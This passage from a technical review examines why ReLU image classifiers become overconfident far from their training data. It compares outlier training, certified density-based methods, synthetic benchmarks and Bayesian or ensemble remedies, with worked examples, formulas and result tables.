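| Places365 (scenes) | 0.665 | 0.906 |

These figures are averages over several test datasets, none of them used in training. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, a network trained with GAN outliers had an AUROC of 0.896, barely above the baseline of 0.881. Exposing it to real photographs raised its AUROC to 0.972.

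The variety of outliers seems to matter more than their number. Using 50,000 of the web images worked almost as well as using many more, whereas CIFAR-10 photographs, which cover only ten classes, hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier. Adding noise to training images did not produce useful outliers, because the network memorised the statistical pattern of the noise. Similarly, a text classifier could lower the outlier term by learning some superficial cue unless Hendrycks and colleagues first made the outlier text resemble the training text.

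The outliers don't have to resemble the test inputs. The house-number classifier trained against natural photographs also became better at detecting emoji-like icons. But some of the "unseen" classes in the test photographs may have been among the outliers, because removing the exact CIFAR images from a huge web collection doesn't remove other photographs of the same kinds of object. Li and colleagues object more broadly that outlier training doesn't address the question a detector should answer.

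Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a reject class and found it less competitive than the uniform target. Lee and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10 with house numbers as outliers, where the AUROC on scenes was 0.056 with a reject class and 0.348 with a uniform target. Both figures are worse than guessing, so this comparison is weak evidence, but I find their explanation plausible that a classifier with a reject class can learn to recognise the particular outliers it was trained on. Vernekar and colleagues suspect that the cause was poor coverage of the edge. A reject class may extrapolate better in distance, as on the line, but not to new kinds of picture.

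### Noise and worst-case noise

Hein and colleagues wanted to choose outliers without assuming anything about which inputs the classifier will receive. Half of their outliers are uniform noise and half are training images with the pixels shuffled. They blur both kinds and then stretch the contrast to the full range. Their outlier term penalises the logarithm of the highest class probability, so it is also lowest when that probability is 1/K. They call this method CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation).

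ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training) makes the outliers harder. For each noise image z, it searches for the image u that gets the highest confidence among all those within 0.3 of z at every pixel, and applies the penalty there:

λ × average over z of [max over u of log max_k p_k(u)].

The search takes 40 gradient steps during training. At test time, Hein and colleagues ran a stronger search of 200 steps to produce what they call adversarial noise. The table gives the mean maximum confidence of their CIFAR-10 networks.

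| Test images | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

CEDA and ACET both remove confidence on the noise used in training, but only ACET also removes it in the surrounding region. CEDA's average confidence is 0.100 on noise but 0.985 on adversarial noise, so a low average does not rule out high confidence on nearby inputs. Accuracy on familiar images hardly changed.

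Noise training did not help with photographs of unfamiliar objects. Confidence on CIFAR-100 images stayed at about 0.76, and the AUROC went from 0.856 to 0.850 with CEDA and 0.852 with ACET. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images are structured like the familiar ones. The large drop in confidence on house numbers may also not be robust. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained their own CIFAR-10 networks in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* and got a mean confidence on house numbers of 0.842 for the plain network, 0.716 for CEDA and 0.822 for ACET.

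ACET also affects inputs outside the pixel range, but unevenly. Hein and colleagues repeated their scaling test, which multiplies a noise image by an increasing factor until the network reaches 99.9% confidence.

| Training set | Median factor, plain | Median factor, ACET | Share above 95% after projection, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 50.2% |
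| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 0.0% |

The theorem still applies because ACET changes the network's weights but not the kind of function it computes. ACET's outliers all lie in or near the valid pixel range, so training never evaluates confidence in the outer linear regions. On MNIST, the slopes of the leading logits are apparently almost equal in those regions, so confidence still rises, but only much farther from the data. On CIFAR-100, ACET removed the high confidence on the projected images, which are valid pictures, but didn't change the scaling factor needed to reach high confidence.

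### What a guarantee requires

Proving that a classifier has low confidence far from the training data requires changing the function it computes. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) build the formula for the ideal classifier given above into the output. An ordinary network supplies the class probabilities P(k | x), and two explicit density models supply p_in and p_out. They train all three together on labelled data and outliers, and call the method CCU (certified certain uncertainty).

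Since P(k | x) can't exceed 1, no class can get more than

(1/K) × [1 + (K - 1) p_in/(λ p_out)],

however confident the underlying network is. The guarantee therefore comes down to making p_in/p_out vanish far from the data. Meinke and Hein use mixtures of Gaussians for both densities and require every Gaussian in the outlier model to be wider than every Gaussian in the data model. In the tails, the wider ones then always win. A more powerful density model, such as a GAN or a variational autoencoder, would fit images better, but its density far from the data is hard to control.

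On the line, let p_in be the true density of the two classes and p_out a Gaussian centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 5, and take λ = 1. The confidence is 0.783 at t = 1 and 0.501 at t = 5, and it approaches 0.5 further out, even though the confidence of the underlying linear classifier keeps rising. If p_out had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead, it would fall toward zero faster than p_in, and the confidence at t = 5 would be back at 0.99995. Meinke and Hein prevent this during training by keeping every outlier Gaussian at least twice as wide as the widest data Gaussian.

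The same formula gives an upper limit on confidence over a whole ball of inputs. For each of 200 noise images, Meinke and Hein computed the largest ball in which CCU's confidence provably stays within 1.1 times 1/K, then searched these balls for images on which other methods were confident. The search always found an image with higher confidence than the median familiar image for both a plain CIFAR-10 network and one trained with Outlier Exposure. For ACET, it never found one on CIFAR-10 but did in 3.5% of cases on CIFAR-100. ACET came close to CCU in this test, although it has no proven limit on its confidence.

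None of this guarantees low confidence on an unfamiliar photograph, because the photograph can lie where p_in is high compared with p_out. When Tang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 version of CCU with web photographs as outliers, its mean confidence on CIFAR-100 images was 0.815, not far below the plain network's 0.860.

### Blended images from optimal transport

Tang and colleagues choose outliers near the data in a new way. An autoencoder compresses each training image into a code, which is 256 numbers long for small images. Optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another at the lowest total transport cost, then maps a uniform distribution over the code space onto the training codes. This map divides the space into convex cells, one for each training image, and jumps at the border between two cells.

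The method, called OTIS (optimal transport-induced OOD samples), ranks the borders by the angle between the codes on either side and keeps the top 10%. For each border it keeps, it mixes the two codes in varying proportions and decodes the mixtures, which typically look like blurred blends of two pictures. These blends make up half of each training batch, and their target is a uniform distribution over the classes.

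The table compares a plain CIFAR-10 network with one trained this way.

| Test images | Mean confidence, plain | Mean confidence, OTIS | AUROC, plain | AUROC, OTIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.842 | 0.132 | 0.913 | 0.998 |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 0.772 | 0.304 | 0.938 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.648 | 0.884 | 0.872 |

OTIS lowers confidence on CIFAR-100 images much more than noise training does, and it needs no outside photographs. But the AUROC fell slightly, so the lower confidence did not make these images easier to separate from familiar ones. It still helps anyone who reads the probabilities directly. Choosing the borders by angle seems to matter, since blends from random borders, or from pairs of images chosen without optimal transport, reduced confidence less.

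In Tang and colleagues' own results, the method raised test error from 5.79% to 7.52% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.87% to 26.43% on ImageNet, although they state that it doesn't sacrifice accuracy on familiar images. One possible reason is that the method blends pictures without using class labels, so it may sometimes mix two of the same class and train the network to be less confident about images it should recognise.

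On ImageNet the gains were smaller. Mean confidence on unfamiliar plant and animal photographs from iNaturalist fell from 0.358 to 0.310. With the detector set to accept 95% of familiar images, the share of these photographs it accepted fell from 52.8% to 49.2%. Mean confidence on familiar images rose from 0.797 to 0.889 even though accuracy dropped to about 74%, leaving a gap of about 15 percentage points. Expected calibration error can't be smaller than that gap, so the 2.7% that Tang and colleagues report for ImageNet is hard to reconcile with these figures.

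Their comparison also casts doubt on how well the older results transfer. In their tests, Outlier Exposure lowered the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 0.884 to 0.862, whereas Meinke and Hein had measured a rise from 0.873 to 0.953.

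## How do synthetic tests separate familiar from unfamiliar regions?

In a synthetic test, the experimenter chooses the distributions and can therefore compute the true density of the data and the correct class probabilities. Both are unknown for photographs, so it is hard to judge how confident a classifier should be about a given image. In a two-dimensional test, the experimenter can also check every direction away from the data.

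Mitros and Mac Namee used a synthetic test to compare training objectives. Their seemingly decisive results depend heavily on which outliers the networks saw in training and where the test outliers lay.

### Three training clusters and four test clusters

Mitros and Mac Namee trained a three-layer network on three Gaussian clusters, one for each class, and drew unfamiliar test inputs from four more Gaussians in other places. They compared four training methods: cross-entropy, cross-entropy plus dropout (which switches off random units, here at test time too), and two objectives of their own, ContReg and ContRank. They scored the test inputs by confidence, by entropy and by mutual information, which measures how much the random versions of a network disagree.

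| Objective | Accuracy (%) | AUROC, confidence (%) | AUROC, entropy (%) | AUROC, mutual information (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100 | 61.64 | 61.61 | 63.62 |
| Cross-entropy with dropout | 100 | 75.14 | 73.63 | 73.56 |
| ContReg | 100 | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.99 |
| ContRank | 100 | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.99 |

All four networks classify the familiar test data perfectly, so differences in accuracy can't explain the gap. The paper doesn't report the spread over repeated runs. It also doesn't explain why the single network without dropout has a mutual information AUROC of 63.62%. That network has no random versions to disagree, so its mutual information should be zero for every input and its AUROC exactly 50%.

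### The two new losses

ContReg adds one term to cross-entropy:

loss = -log p(y | x_id) + λ cos(p_id, p_ood),

where x_id is a familiar input with label y, and p_id and p_ood are the network's predictions for that input and for an outlier. ContRank drops the cross-entropy:

loss = max(0, γ + cos(p_id, p_ood)) + λ₁ Σ|p_ood - 1/K| + λ₂ Σ‖y p_id - α‖.

Here y is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, γ is a margin, and α is the confidence the user wants on familiar inputs.

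The paper defines p_id and p_ood as maximum softmax probabilities, which are single numbers. The cosine similarity of two positive numbers is always 1, so under this definition ContReg's extra term is a constant, and the objective trains exactly as cross-entropy does. ContRank couldn't train a classifier at all, because none of its terms would depend on whether the most probable class is the correct one. Collecting the maximum probabilities of a batch into a vector wouldn't help ContReg much, since halving the confidence on every outlier would leave the cosine similarity unchanged.

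The reported scores therefore suggest that the experiments used a different definition. Mitros's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Neural Networks for Out of Distribution Detection* (2022), gives a plausible one, in which both objectives act on whole probability distributions and the cosine is an inner product divided by two lengths.

When the cosine compares whole predicted distributions, the sign of λ matters a great deal. If the network predicts (1, 0, 0) for a familiar input, the cosine is 0.577 when its prediction for the outlier is uniform and 0 when that prediction is (0, 1, 0). A positive λ therefore rewards the network for confidently putting the outlier in another class. Pairing the outlier with familiar inputs from all the classes doesn't remove the problem. If the K classes are equally common and the familiar predictions are certain, the average cosine is 1/(K‖p_ood‖), where p_ood is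 the prediction for the outlier. For three classes, that average is 0.577 when p_ood is uniform and 0.333 when it is certain.

A positive λ favours confident predictions on outliers, and a negative λ favours uncertain ones. Both texts describe the aim as a larger angle between the two predictions, which implies a positive λ, but both also discuss λ = -1. Neither text gives the value used, though an AUROC of 99.99% for confidence fits a negative value much better.

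ContRank is easier to interpret because its λ₁ term pulls the outlier's probabilities towards 1/K, as other outlier terms do. The cosine of two probability vectors is never negative, so with a positive γ the maximum has no effect and the first term equals γ plus the cosine. This term favours confident predictions on outliers, as ContReg does with a positive λ, so only the λ₁ term can make the classifier uncertain about them.

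### Where did the training outliers come from?

ContReg and ContRank both need outliers during training, while the cross-entropy networks receive none. The 61.64% and 99.99% results therefore reflect differences in both the training objective and the training data.

Mitros and Mac Namee write that the network trains on the familiar synthetic data, and they don't describe any training outliers for this test. The thesis gives the number of training points (50,000) and test points (10,000), but it doesn't describe any training outliers either. The outliers in the loss and the four test clusters may share a distribution, since both texts use the same symbol for them, but the shared symbol doesn't establish this. Neither text gives the centres or widths of the clusters. The front page of Mitros and Mac Namee's code repository lists only the image datasets.

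If training and test outliers share a distribution, almost any outlier term should score close to 100%. The ideal classifier for a uniform target has a confidence near 1/3 wherever outliers greatly outnumber labelled examples, as they would at all four test clusters. The network would only have to tell seven well-separated clusters apart, which is about as hard as the classification it already does perfectly. The score would be more informative if the training outliers lay in different regions from the test outliers.

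It would be more accurate to describe the new objectives as training a classifier to separate its data from its outliers than as density estimators. The evidence for density estimation is a set of plots that the paper calls decision boundaries, but the thesis explains that their colours show the OOD score. With an outlier term, confidence depends on the ratio of the training density to the outlier density, not on the training density alone. For three well-separated classes and equal weight on training and outlier data, the ideal confidence is 0.99993 where the ratio is 10,000 and 0.9999993 where it is a million, so a hundredfold difference in density would be invisible on such a plot.

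### How cluster positions set the score

The 61.64% for cross-entropy has a different weakness, which is that it depends on where the four test clusters lie.

Suppose three classes have centres 6 units from the origin and 120 degrees apart, and each cluster has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If each class's logit is how far an input lies from the origin in the direction of that class's centre, the boundaries are the maximum-margin ones for the three centres, and the classifier mislabels about two inputs in ten million.

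At distance r along a class's own ray, the logits are r, -r/2 and -r/2, so the confidence is

1 / (1 + 2 exp(-1.5r)),

which tends to 1. On the bisector between two classes, the logits are r/2, r/2 and -r, and the confidence is

1 / (2 + exp(-1.5r)),

which never reaches 1/2. Now put an unfamiliar cluster of the same width at a distance of 12. For comparison, the confidence at the centre of a training cluster is 0.99975.

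| Angle from the nearest class ray | Confidence at the centre of the unfamiliar cluster | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.99999997 | below 0.001 |
| 15° | 0.9999996 | 0.002 |
| 30° | 0.99997 | 0.15 |
| 45° | 0.995 | 0.87 |
| 60° (the bisector) | 0.5 | 0.999 |

The same classifier appears either almost perfect or almost completely wrong, depending on the angle. At 45 degrees, it gives a wrong answer with 99.5% confidence but still separates the cluster fairly well.

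The AUROC counts every pair of a familiar and an unfamiliar input equally, so with several unfamiliar clusters of equal size, it is the average of their separate AUROCs. Two clusters on class rays and two on bisectors give about 0.5, the score random guessing would get, even though the ranking is nearly always right for two of the clusters and nearly always wrong for the other two. Four clusters at the corners of a square around the origin give 0.33 if one corner is on a class ray, and 0.44 if the square is turned by 15 degrees.

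A simple choice of cluster positions also comes close to the published score of 61.64%. Four clusters average roughly 0.62 if one is at the origin, one on a bisector, one on a class ray and one about 37 degrees from a class ray. The published score therefore can't be read as a general property of cross-entropy. This example doesn't reconstruct the experiment, whose cluster positions are unknown and whose network may not be linear.

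Averaged over all directions, the AUROC of this classifier also falls with distance, from about 0.38 at a distance of 12 to 0.19 at 24 and 0.07 at 60. The strip of low confidence around each boundary keeps the same width, so it takes up a smaller share of a larger circle.

Even rounding can change the result. To match the true class probabilities in this example, the logits would need to be six times as large. Single-precision arithmetic would then round the confidence to exactly 1 for nearly all the familiar inputs and for the whole unfamiliar cluster on the class ray. AUROC counts a tie as half a correct ranking, so its value for that cluster would rise from almost 0 to about 0.5. Ranking inputs by the gap between their two largest logits would avoid these ties.

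### The same objectives on photographs

Mitros and Mac Namee also trained a large residual network on image datasets, and this time they identify the training outliers. For each familiar dataset, they took the outliers from one unfamiliar dataset, then tested on separate images from it and on two other datasets. The AUROCs below are calculated from confidence, and an asterisk marks the dataset used for training outliers.

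| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Cross-entropy (%) | ContReg (%) | ContRank (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100* | 86.15 | 92.23 | 94.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 89.60 | 99.18 | 95.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bedrooms (LSUN) | 88.54 | 92.44 | 94.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 73.41 | 72.94 | 68.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN)* | 71.44 | 99.68 | 99.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | Bedrooms (LSUN) | 75.38 | 70.50 | 62.17 |

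For CIFAR-100, the new objectives came close to their score on the synthetic test only on house numbers, which were the training outliers. On the other two datasets, both objectives did worse than plain cross-entropy, and ContRank lost 13 points on bedrooms. When CIFAR-10 was the familiar data, the training outliers were photographs of 100 kinds of object, and the benefit extended to both of the other datasets.

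Mitros and Mac Namee suggest that outliers lose their value when the familiar data cover a broader set of features than the outliers do, because the two then conflict. That may be part of the reason, but house numbers are hardly a subset of CIFAR-100. A simpler explanation is that the network learned to recognise house numbers, which does little to help it identify bedrooms as unfamiliar. Hendrycks and colleagues' finding that varied outliers work better also fits this explanation.

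The image experiments include a control that the synthetic test lacks: a network trained with cross-entropy and a plain penalty that pulls predictions on the outliers towards 1/K. With entropy as the score, this control raised the AUROC by an average of 5.15% over twelve pairs of datasets, compared with 6.26% for ContReg and 4.80% for ContRank. ContReg did better than the control on bedrooms with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data (71.39% against 63.67%), but worse on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data (92.74% against 95.74%). Most of the average gain therefore seems to come from the outliers rather than the cosine.

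Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell, from 95.06% to 90.76% with ContReg and 89.01% with ContRank. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 77.44% to 72.78% with ContReg and 64.32% with ContRank. The thesis calls the reduction small, which is hard to accept for ContRank's 13-point loss on CIFAR-100. The synthetic test could not show this loss because every network scored 100% on it.

### Overlapping classes

A synthetic test needs overlapping classes to show whether a score can distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones that are hard to classify. Malinin and Gales (2018) tested this in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, using three Gaussian classes with equally spaced centres. They ran the test once with a standard deviation of 1, which keeps the classes apart, and once with 4, which makes them overlap.

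A prior network outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities. For three classes, it outputs a Dirichlet distribution with three positive parameters, and the predicted probability of each class is its parameter divided by their sum. Parameters of (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) both give probabilities of 1/3, so the entropy of the prediction is the same. But the first distribution is spread evenly over all possible class probabilities, while the second is concentrated near equal ones. Differential entropy, which measures this spread, is about -0.7 for the first and -4.5 for the second. Training pushes the network towards a flat distribution on outliers and a concentrated one on labelled data.

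When the classes were separate, entropy and differential entropy were both low near the data and high elsewhere. When the classes overlapped, entropy was high both between the classes and far from the data, while differential entropy was high only outside the training region. This comparison is fairer than one between separately trained networks because both scores come from the same network and the same outliers.

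Malinin and Gales then tested for the same effect in images. They added strong noise to MNIST digits, in both training and testing, and used characters from other alphabets as unfamiliar inputs. The AUROC of an ordinary network's entropy fell from 0.988 without noise to 0.584 with it. The AUROC of the prior network's differential entropy barely changed, from 1.000 to 0.998, but that of its mutual information dropped to 0.223, far worse than guessing. Differential entropy therefore held up better than entropy when classes overlapped, as expected from the results on the plane, at least on simple images.

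Data with overlapping classes can also expose a fault in a training objective. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019) trained prior networks on an artificial three-class dataset with two versions of the objective, which measure the divergence between the network's output and its target in opposite directions. Both versions gave outliers the same weight as labelled data. With the original direction, total uncertainty was as high along the decision boundaries as outside the data, and the estimate of class overlap was wrong. With the direction reversed, the estimates followed the structure of the data much better. Such an error would be harder to spot on photographs, where nobody knows the true overlap.

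### Curved classes and blank images

The "two moons" test, which uses two interlocking crescents, requires a method to follow curved classes and lower its confidence both in the hollows between them and further out. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used it to compare gradient penalties, and Liu, Padhy and colleagues used it to show that SNGP needed both of its components. Mapping confidence across the plane avoids having to choose where to put test clusters, but the map covers only the plotted area. The test is also poor at detecting feature collapse, because a network with only two inputs has much less information to discard than an image network.

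*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) proposes 17 synthetic "unit tests" for ImageNet classifiers, including sets of black, white, grey and single-colour images. Each set has 400 images with the sizes and file formats of real ImageNet pictures. A detector whose threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the synthetic ones. The tests accompany NINCO, a collection of photographs checked by hand to contain no ImageNet objects. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses NINCO as a benchmark.

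Bitterwolf and colleagues found that many detectors failed these supposedly easy tests, including some of the best on photographs. One of these uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of each class, allowing for how much the features normally vary. With a pretrained vision transformer, it was the best detector overall on NINCO and accepted none of the black, white or grey images. With ConvNeXt, a pretrained convolutional network, it accepted all of them but only 2.8% of the single-colour images, so a detector can pass one of these tests and fail another.

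A failure like this matters in practice because a broken or covered camera can produce a black image. Unit tests can reveal it, but passing them is only weak evidence that a detector will recognize objects as unfamiliar. In each of the three networks that Bitterwolf and colleagues show in detail, plain softmax confidence rejected all the black, white and grey images, but the better detectors clearly outperformed it on photographs.

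Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend counting failed tests instead of averaging the results, because an average can hide a complete failure on one test. If a detector accepts every image in one of the 17 sets and none in the others, its average acceptance rate is 5.9%, which is below their threshold for failing a single test. For the same reason, a separate AUROC for each of Mitros and Mac Namee's four clusters would have been much more informative than the average.

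### A fairer synthetic comparison

A comparison of training objectives should use the same network, starting weights, amount of tuning and OOD score for each objective. If one objective uses outliers, the others should too. For ContReg and ContRank, the natural control is cross-entropy with a uniform target on the same outliers. Repeating each run with several sets of starting weights would show how much the behaviour far from the data depends on them.

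The test outliers should also differ from the training outliers in a known way. For example, the training outliers could cover one half of a ring around the three classes, and the test clusters could lie in the other half and further out. The experimenter could then move the test clusters around the ring and outwards, and plot AUROC and mean confidence for each one. A second version with overlapping classes would test whether the objective lowers confidence only where it should. If ContReg still beat the uniform target in the uncovered half without losing accuracy, that would be evidence that the cosine term itself helps.

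## Do Bayesian, ensemble and evidential methods restore doubt?

A network's behaviour far from the training data depends partly on its starting weights, so networks trained on the same data with the same objective can make different predictions there. Bayesian and ensemble methods average the predictions of many plausible networks. Evidential methods instead train a single network to estimate the uncertainty in its own probabilities.

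### Averaging networks that disagree

Averaging the predictions of several networks can help, but it lowers confidence only where the networks disagree. In the small ReLU network with three hidden units, output weights of -3, -2 and -1 for the third unit fit the two training points equally well. At x = 20, the three resulting networks assign probabilities of 0.00002, 0.998 and almost exactly 1 to the right-hand class, for an average of 0.666. At the training point x = 1, all three assign it 0.881, so the average is also 0.881.

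The Bayesian version of this average is

P(k | x) = ∫ P(k | x, w) p(w | data) dw,

where w stands for all the weights and p(w | data), the posterior distribution, measures how plausible each setting is given the training data. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so practical methods average over a sample of networks. A deep ensemble trains several networks, often about five, from different random starting weights. Dropout at test time needs only one trained network. It makes many passes over the same input, switches off a different random selection of units on each pass, and averages the outputs. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, treat both as approximations to the integral.

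Each member of a ReLU ensemble is itself a ReLU network, as is each thinned network under dropout. Far enough from the training data, each one normally assigns nearly all its probability to a single class, so the average probability for a class approaches the fraction of networks that predict it. With two classes and five members, the ensemble's confidence can only approach 1, 0.8 or 0.6.

Ensemble members need not disagree, though. When linear classifiers are trained on a large sample from the two Gaussian classes, cross-entropy has a single minimum, so they all reach the same weight from any starting point. An ensemble of them is therefore exactly as confident at t = 5 as a single member.

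Disagreement can also serve as an OOD score. One measure of it is mutual information, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. For the three small networks, it is 0 at the training points and 0.63 at x = 20, close to the two-class maximum of 0.69. If all three networks had given each class a probability of 0.5 at x = 20, the confidence would be lower, but the mutual information would be 0.

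### A Gaussian over the last layer

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) show in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that uncertainty about the last layer alone can keep confidence below 1. After ordinary training, they place a Gaussian distribution over that layer's weights, centred on the trained values. A Laplace approximation sets the Gaussian's width from the curvature of the training loss, including its penalty on large weights, so the Gaussian is wide in directions where changing the weights barely raises the loss.

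For two classes, let φ(x) be the features, and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of the weights that turn them into a logit difference. The logit difference then has mean m = μ·φ(x) and variance v = φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x). The average probability has no exact formula, but it is close to

1 / (1 + exp(-z)), with z = m / √(1 + πv/8).

Along a ray, the features of a ReLU network eventually move in a straight line, αu + b, as the factor α grows. The mean m then grows in proportion to α, and so does the standard deviation √v. Their ratio settles down, and z tends to

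μ·u / √((π/8) uᵀΣu).

The size of this limit is at most ‖μ‖ / √(πs/8), where s is the variance of the Gaussian in its narrowest direction. If s is positive, the approximate confidence can't tend to 1.

Suppose the logit difference at position t on the line is wt, where w has mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The logit difference then has mean m = 2t and variance v = t².

| t | Single weight, w = 2 | Average, by the formula | Average, computed directly |
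|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.954 | 0.970 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.977 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.961 | 0.977 |

In the last column, the average tends to 97.7%, the share of weights that are positive. This is because when t is very large, a positive weight gives the right-hand class a probability near 1, and a negative weight gives it a probability near 0. Moving further out stretches the mean and the spread of the logit difference by the same factor, so the share doesn't change, and the limit stays below 1 but doesn't fall to 0.5.

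The decision boundary doesn't move, because z always has the same sign as m. Averaging over dropout passes offers no such guarantee.

The remaining doubt depends on the width of the Gaussian. In this example, a standard deviation of 1 is what the Laplace approximation would give for about 15 training examples and a very weak penalty. With 1,000 examples, the standard deviation would be about 0.12, and the limit would be within about five trillionths of 1. More data narrow the Gaussian over the weight, and the overconfidence returns almost completely. Such high confidence is reasonable if the straight-line model is correct, but the data near the origin can't confirm that the model holds at t = 50.

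For a network that fits its training set almost perfectly, the loss is nearly flat around the trained weights, so the Gaussian's width depends much more on the prior variance, the assumed spread of the weights before training, than on the loss. Kristiadi and colleagues choose this variance after training, aiming for accurate probabilities on held-out familiar images and uncertain ones on uniform noise. This is in effect an outlier term that adjusts only one parameter, so the doubt in their results does not come from labelled data alone.

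For CIFAR-10, they compared an ordinary network with its last-layer Bayesian version. The noise images here have pixel values multiplied by 2,000.

| Test images | Mean confidence, ordinary | Mean confidence, Bayesian | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.971 | 0.928 | | |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.625 | 0.459 | 0.958 | 0.964 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 0.745 | 0.574 | 0.919 | 0.927 |
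| Scaled noise | 0.987 | 0.174 | 0.109 | 1.000 |

The method greatly improves the results on scaled noise, where the theory applies, even though the theorem covers only two classes. On valid photographs it lowers confidence considerably but hardly changes how inputs rank by confidence. On MNIST it failed even on scaled noise, with a mean confidence of 0.999 and an AUROC of 0.096, so a limit below 1 can evidently still be too close to 1 to help. A Gaussian over all the layers, which takes more computation, lowered the mean confidence to 0.556 and raised the AUROC to 0.973.

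### Making doubt grow faster than the logits

Confidence falls to 1/K only if the spread of the logits grows faster than their mean. To make this happen, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, add to each logit a random function drawn from a zero-mean Gaussian process. This process is equivalent to infinitely many ReLU units with kinks spread over the whole input range. An input further out lies beyond more kinks, and each kink adds a random change of slope, so the variance grows like α³ instead of α².

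The standard deviation now grows like α^1.5 and the mean still like α, so z shrinks like 1/√α. On the line, adding 0.1t³ to the variance gives a confidence of 0.926 at t = 5, 0.786 at t = 50 and 0.536 at t = 5,000. For any number of classes K, the theorem gives a limiting confidence of exactly 1/K, under the same kind of approximation as before. Confidence can fall slowly, as it does here, because the speed depends on the size of the added variance.

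The extra variance is negligible near the origin, where the method assumes the training data lie. This protects predictions on familiar inputs, but the basic version also adds little uncertainty for an unfamiliar photograph of ordinary brightness. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore add the same kind of random function to the hidden layers, where such a photograph may lie further from the training data. The table gives the false positive rate at 95%, in per cent, averaged over five unfamiliar datasets (lower is better).

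| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 28.2 | 17.8 | 38.9 | 72.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 23.0 | 11.3 | 51.0 | 74.7 |
| Last-layer Gaussian | 24.8 | 15.7 | 29.8 | 69.5 |
| With extra variance, tuned on familiar images | 3.9 | 13.8 | 29.6 | 65.8 |
| With extra variance, tuned on noise too | 3.6 | 9.6 | 24.2 | 63.0 |

The deep ensemble did worse than a single network on both CIFAR datasets, so averaging over networks doesn't always improve detection. The extra variance helped a lot on MNIST, but on CIFAR-100 even the best version had a 63% error rate. Tuning on noise slightly worsened calibration on familiar images. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar images that lie close to the training data, since one scale per layer can't add much variance to them without also adding some to the familiar images nearby.

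### Regions where uncertainty stops changing

Ulmer and Cinà study what happens when a single input coordinate grows and the others stay fixed, as when one measurement in a patient's record becomes extreme. As in the theorem of Hein and colleagues, the input eventually reaches a last region of each ReLU network, where the logits are Vx + a. Ulmer and Cinà assume that V has no zero entries for any network in the ensemble or any dropout pass. Under this assumption, they prove that four measures of uncertainty settle at fixed levels: the confidence, the entropy of the average prediction, the variance of the class probabilities across networks, and the mutual information. The proof shows that the gradient of each measure with respect to the input tends to zero, so small changes to the input have less and less effect.

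A zero in V means that some logit doesn't respond to some coordinate, which happens, for example, when a decision boundary runs parallel to an axis. Ulmer and Cinà expect this to be rare, and it occurred at about 6.3% of the points in one of their plots. But requiring V to have no zeros is not quite enough for the claim about gradients, because the proof also needs the gap between the largest logit and the others to keep growing. Suppose the two logits are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂. V then has no zeros, but increasing x₁ leaves the difference at x₂, so the prediction stays sensitive to x₂ however large x₁ becomes.

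Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these methods can't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. The theorem alone doesn't establish this, because a fixed confidence level need not be low. The radial basis classifier also settles at a fixed level, but its confidence there is 0.5, which is low enough to detect unfamiliar inputs. An ensemble fails only if its fixed level is similar to its level on familiar data, and that depends on how much its members disagree. Ulmer and Cinà leave this relationship open.

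They trained several kinds of classifier on 500 points from two interlocking crescents and mapped the uncertainty over the surrounding plane. Their plots suggest that disagreement makes a difference.

- The single network had large open-ended regions of constant confidence, separated by a band of doubt along the decision boundary.
- With dropout, mutual information was lowest around the crescents, as it should be, but a tube of low uncertainty also extended into areas without data.
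- An ordinary ensemble shortened this tube, but the variance between its members hardly changed across the plane.
- An anchored ensemble, whose training encourages the members to differ, almost removed the tube and had far less extensive regions of constant uncertainty.

The plots cover only two input dimensions and include no OOD detection scores. They are useful mainly as examples of how methods that all average over networks can behave differently on the same data.

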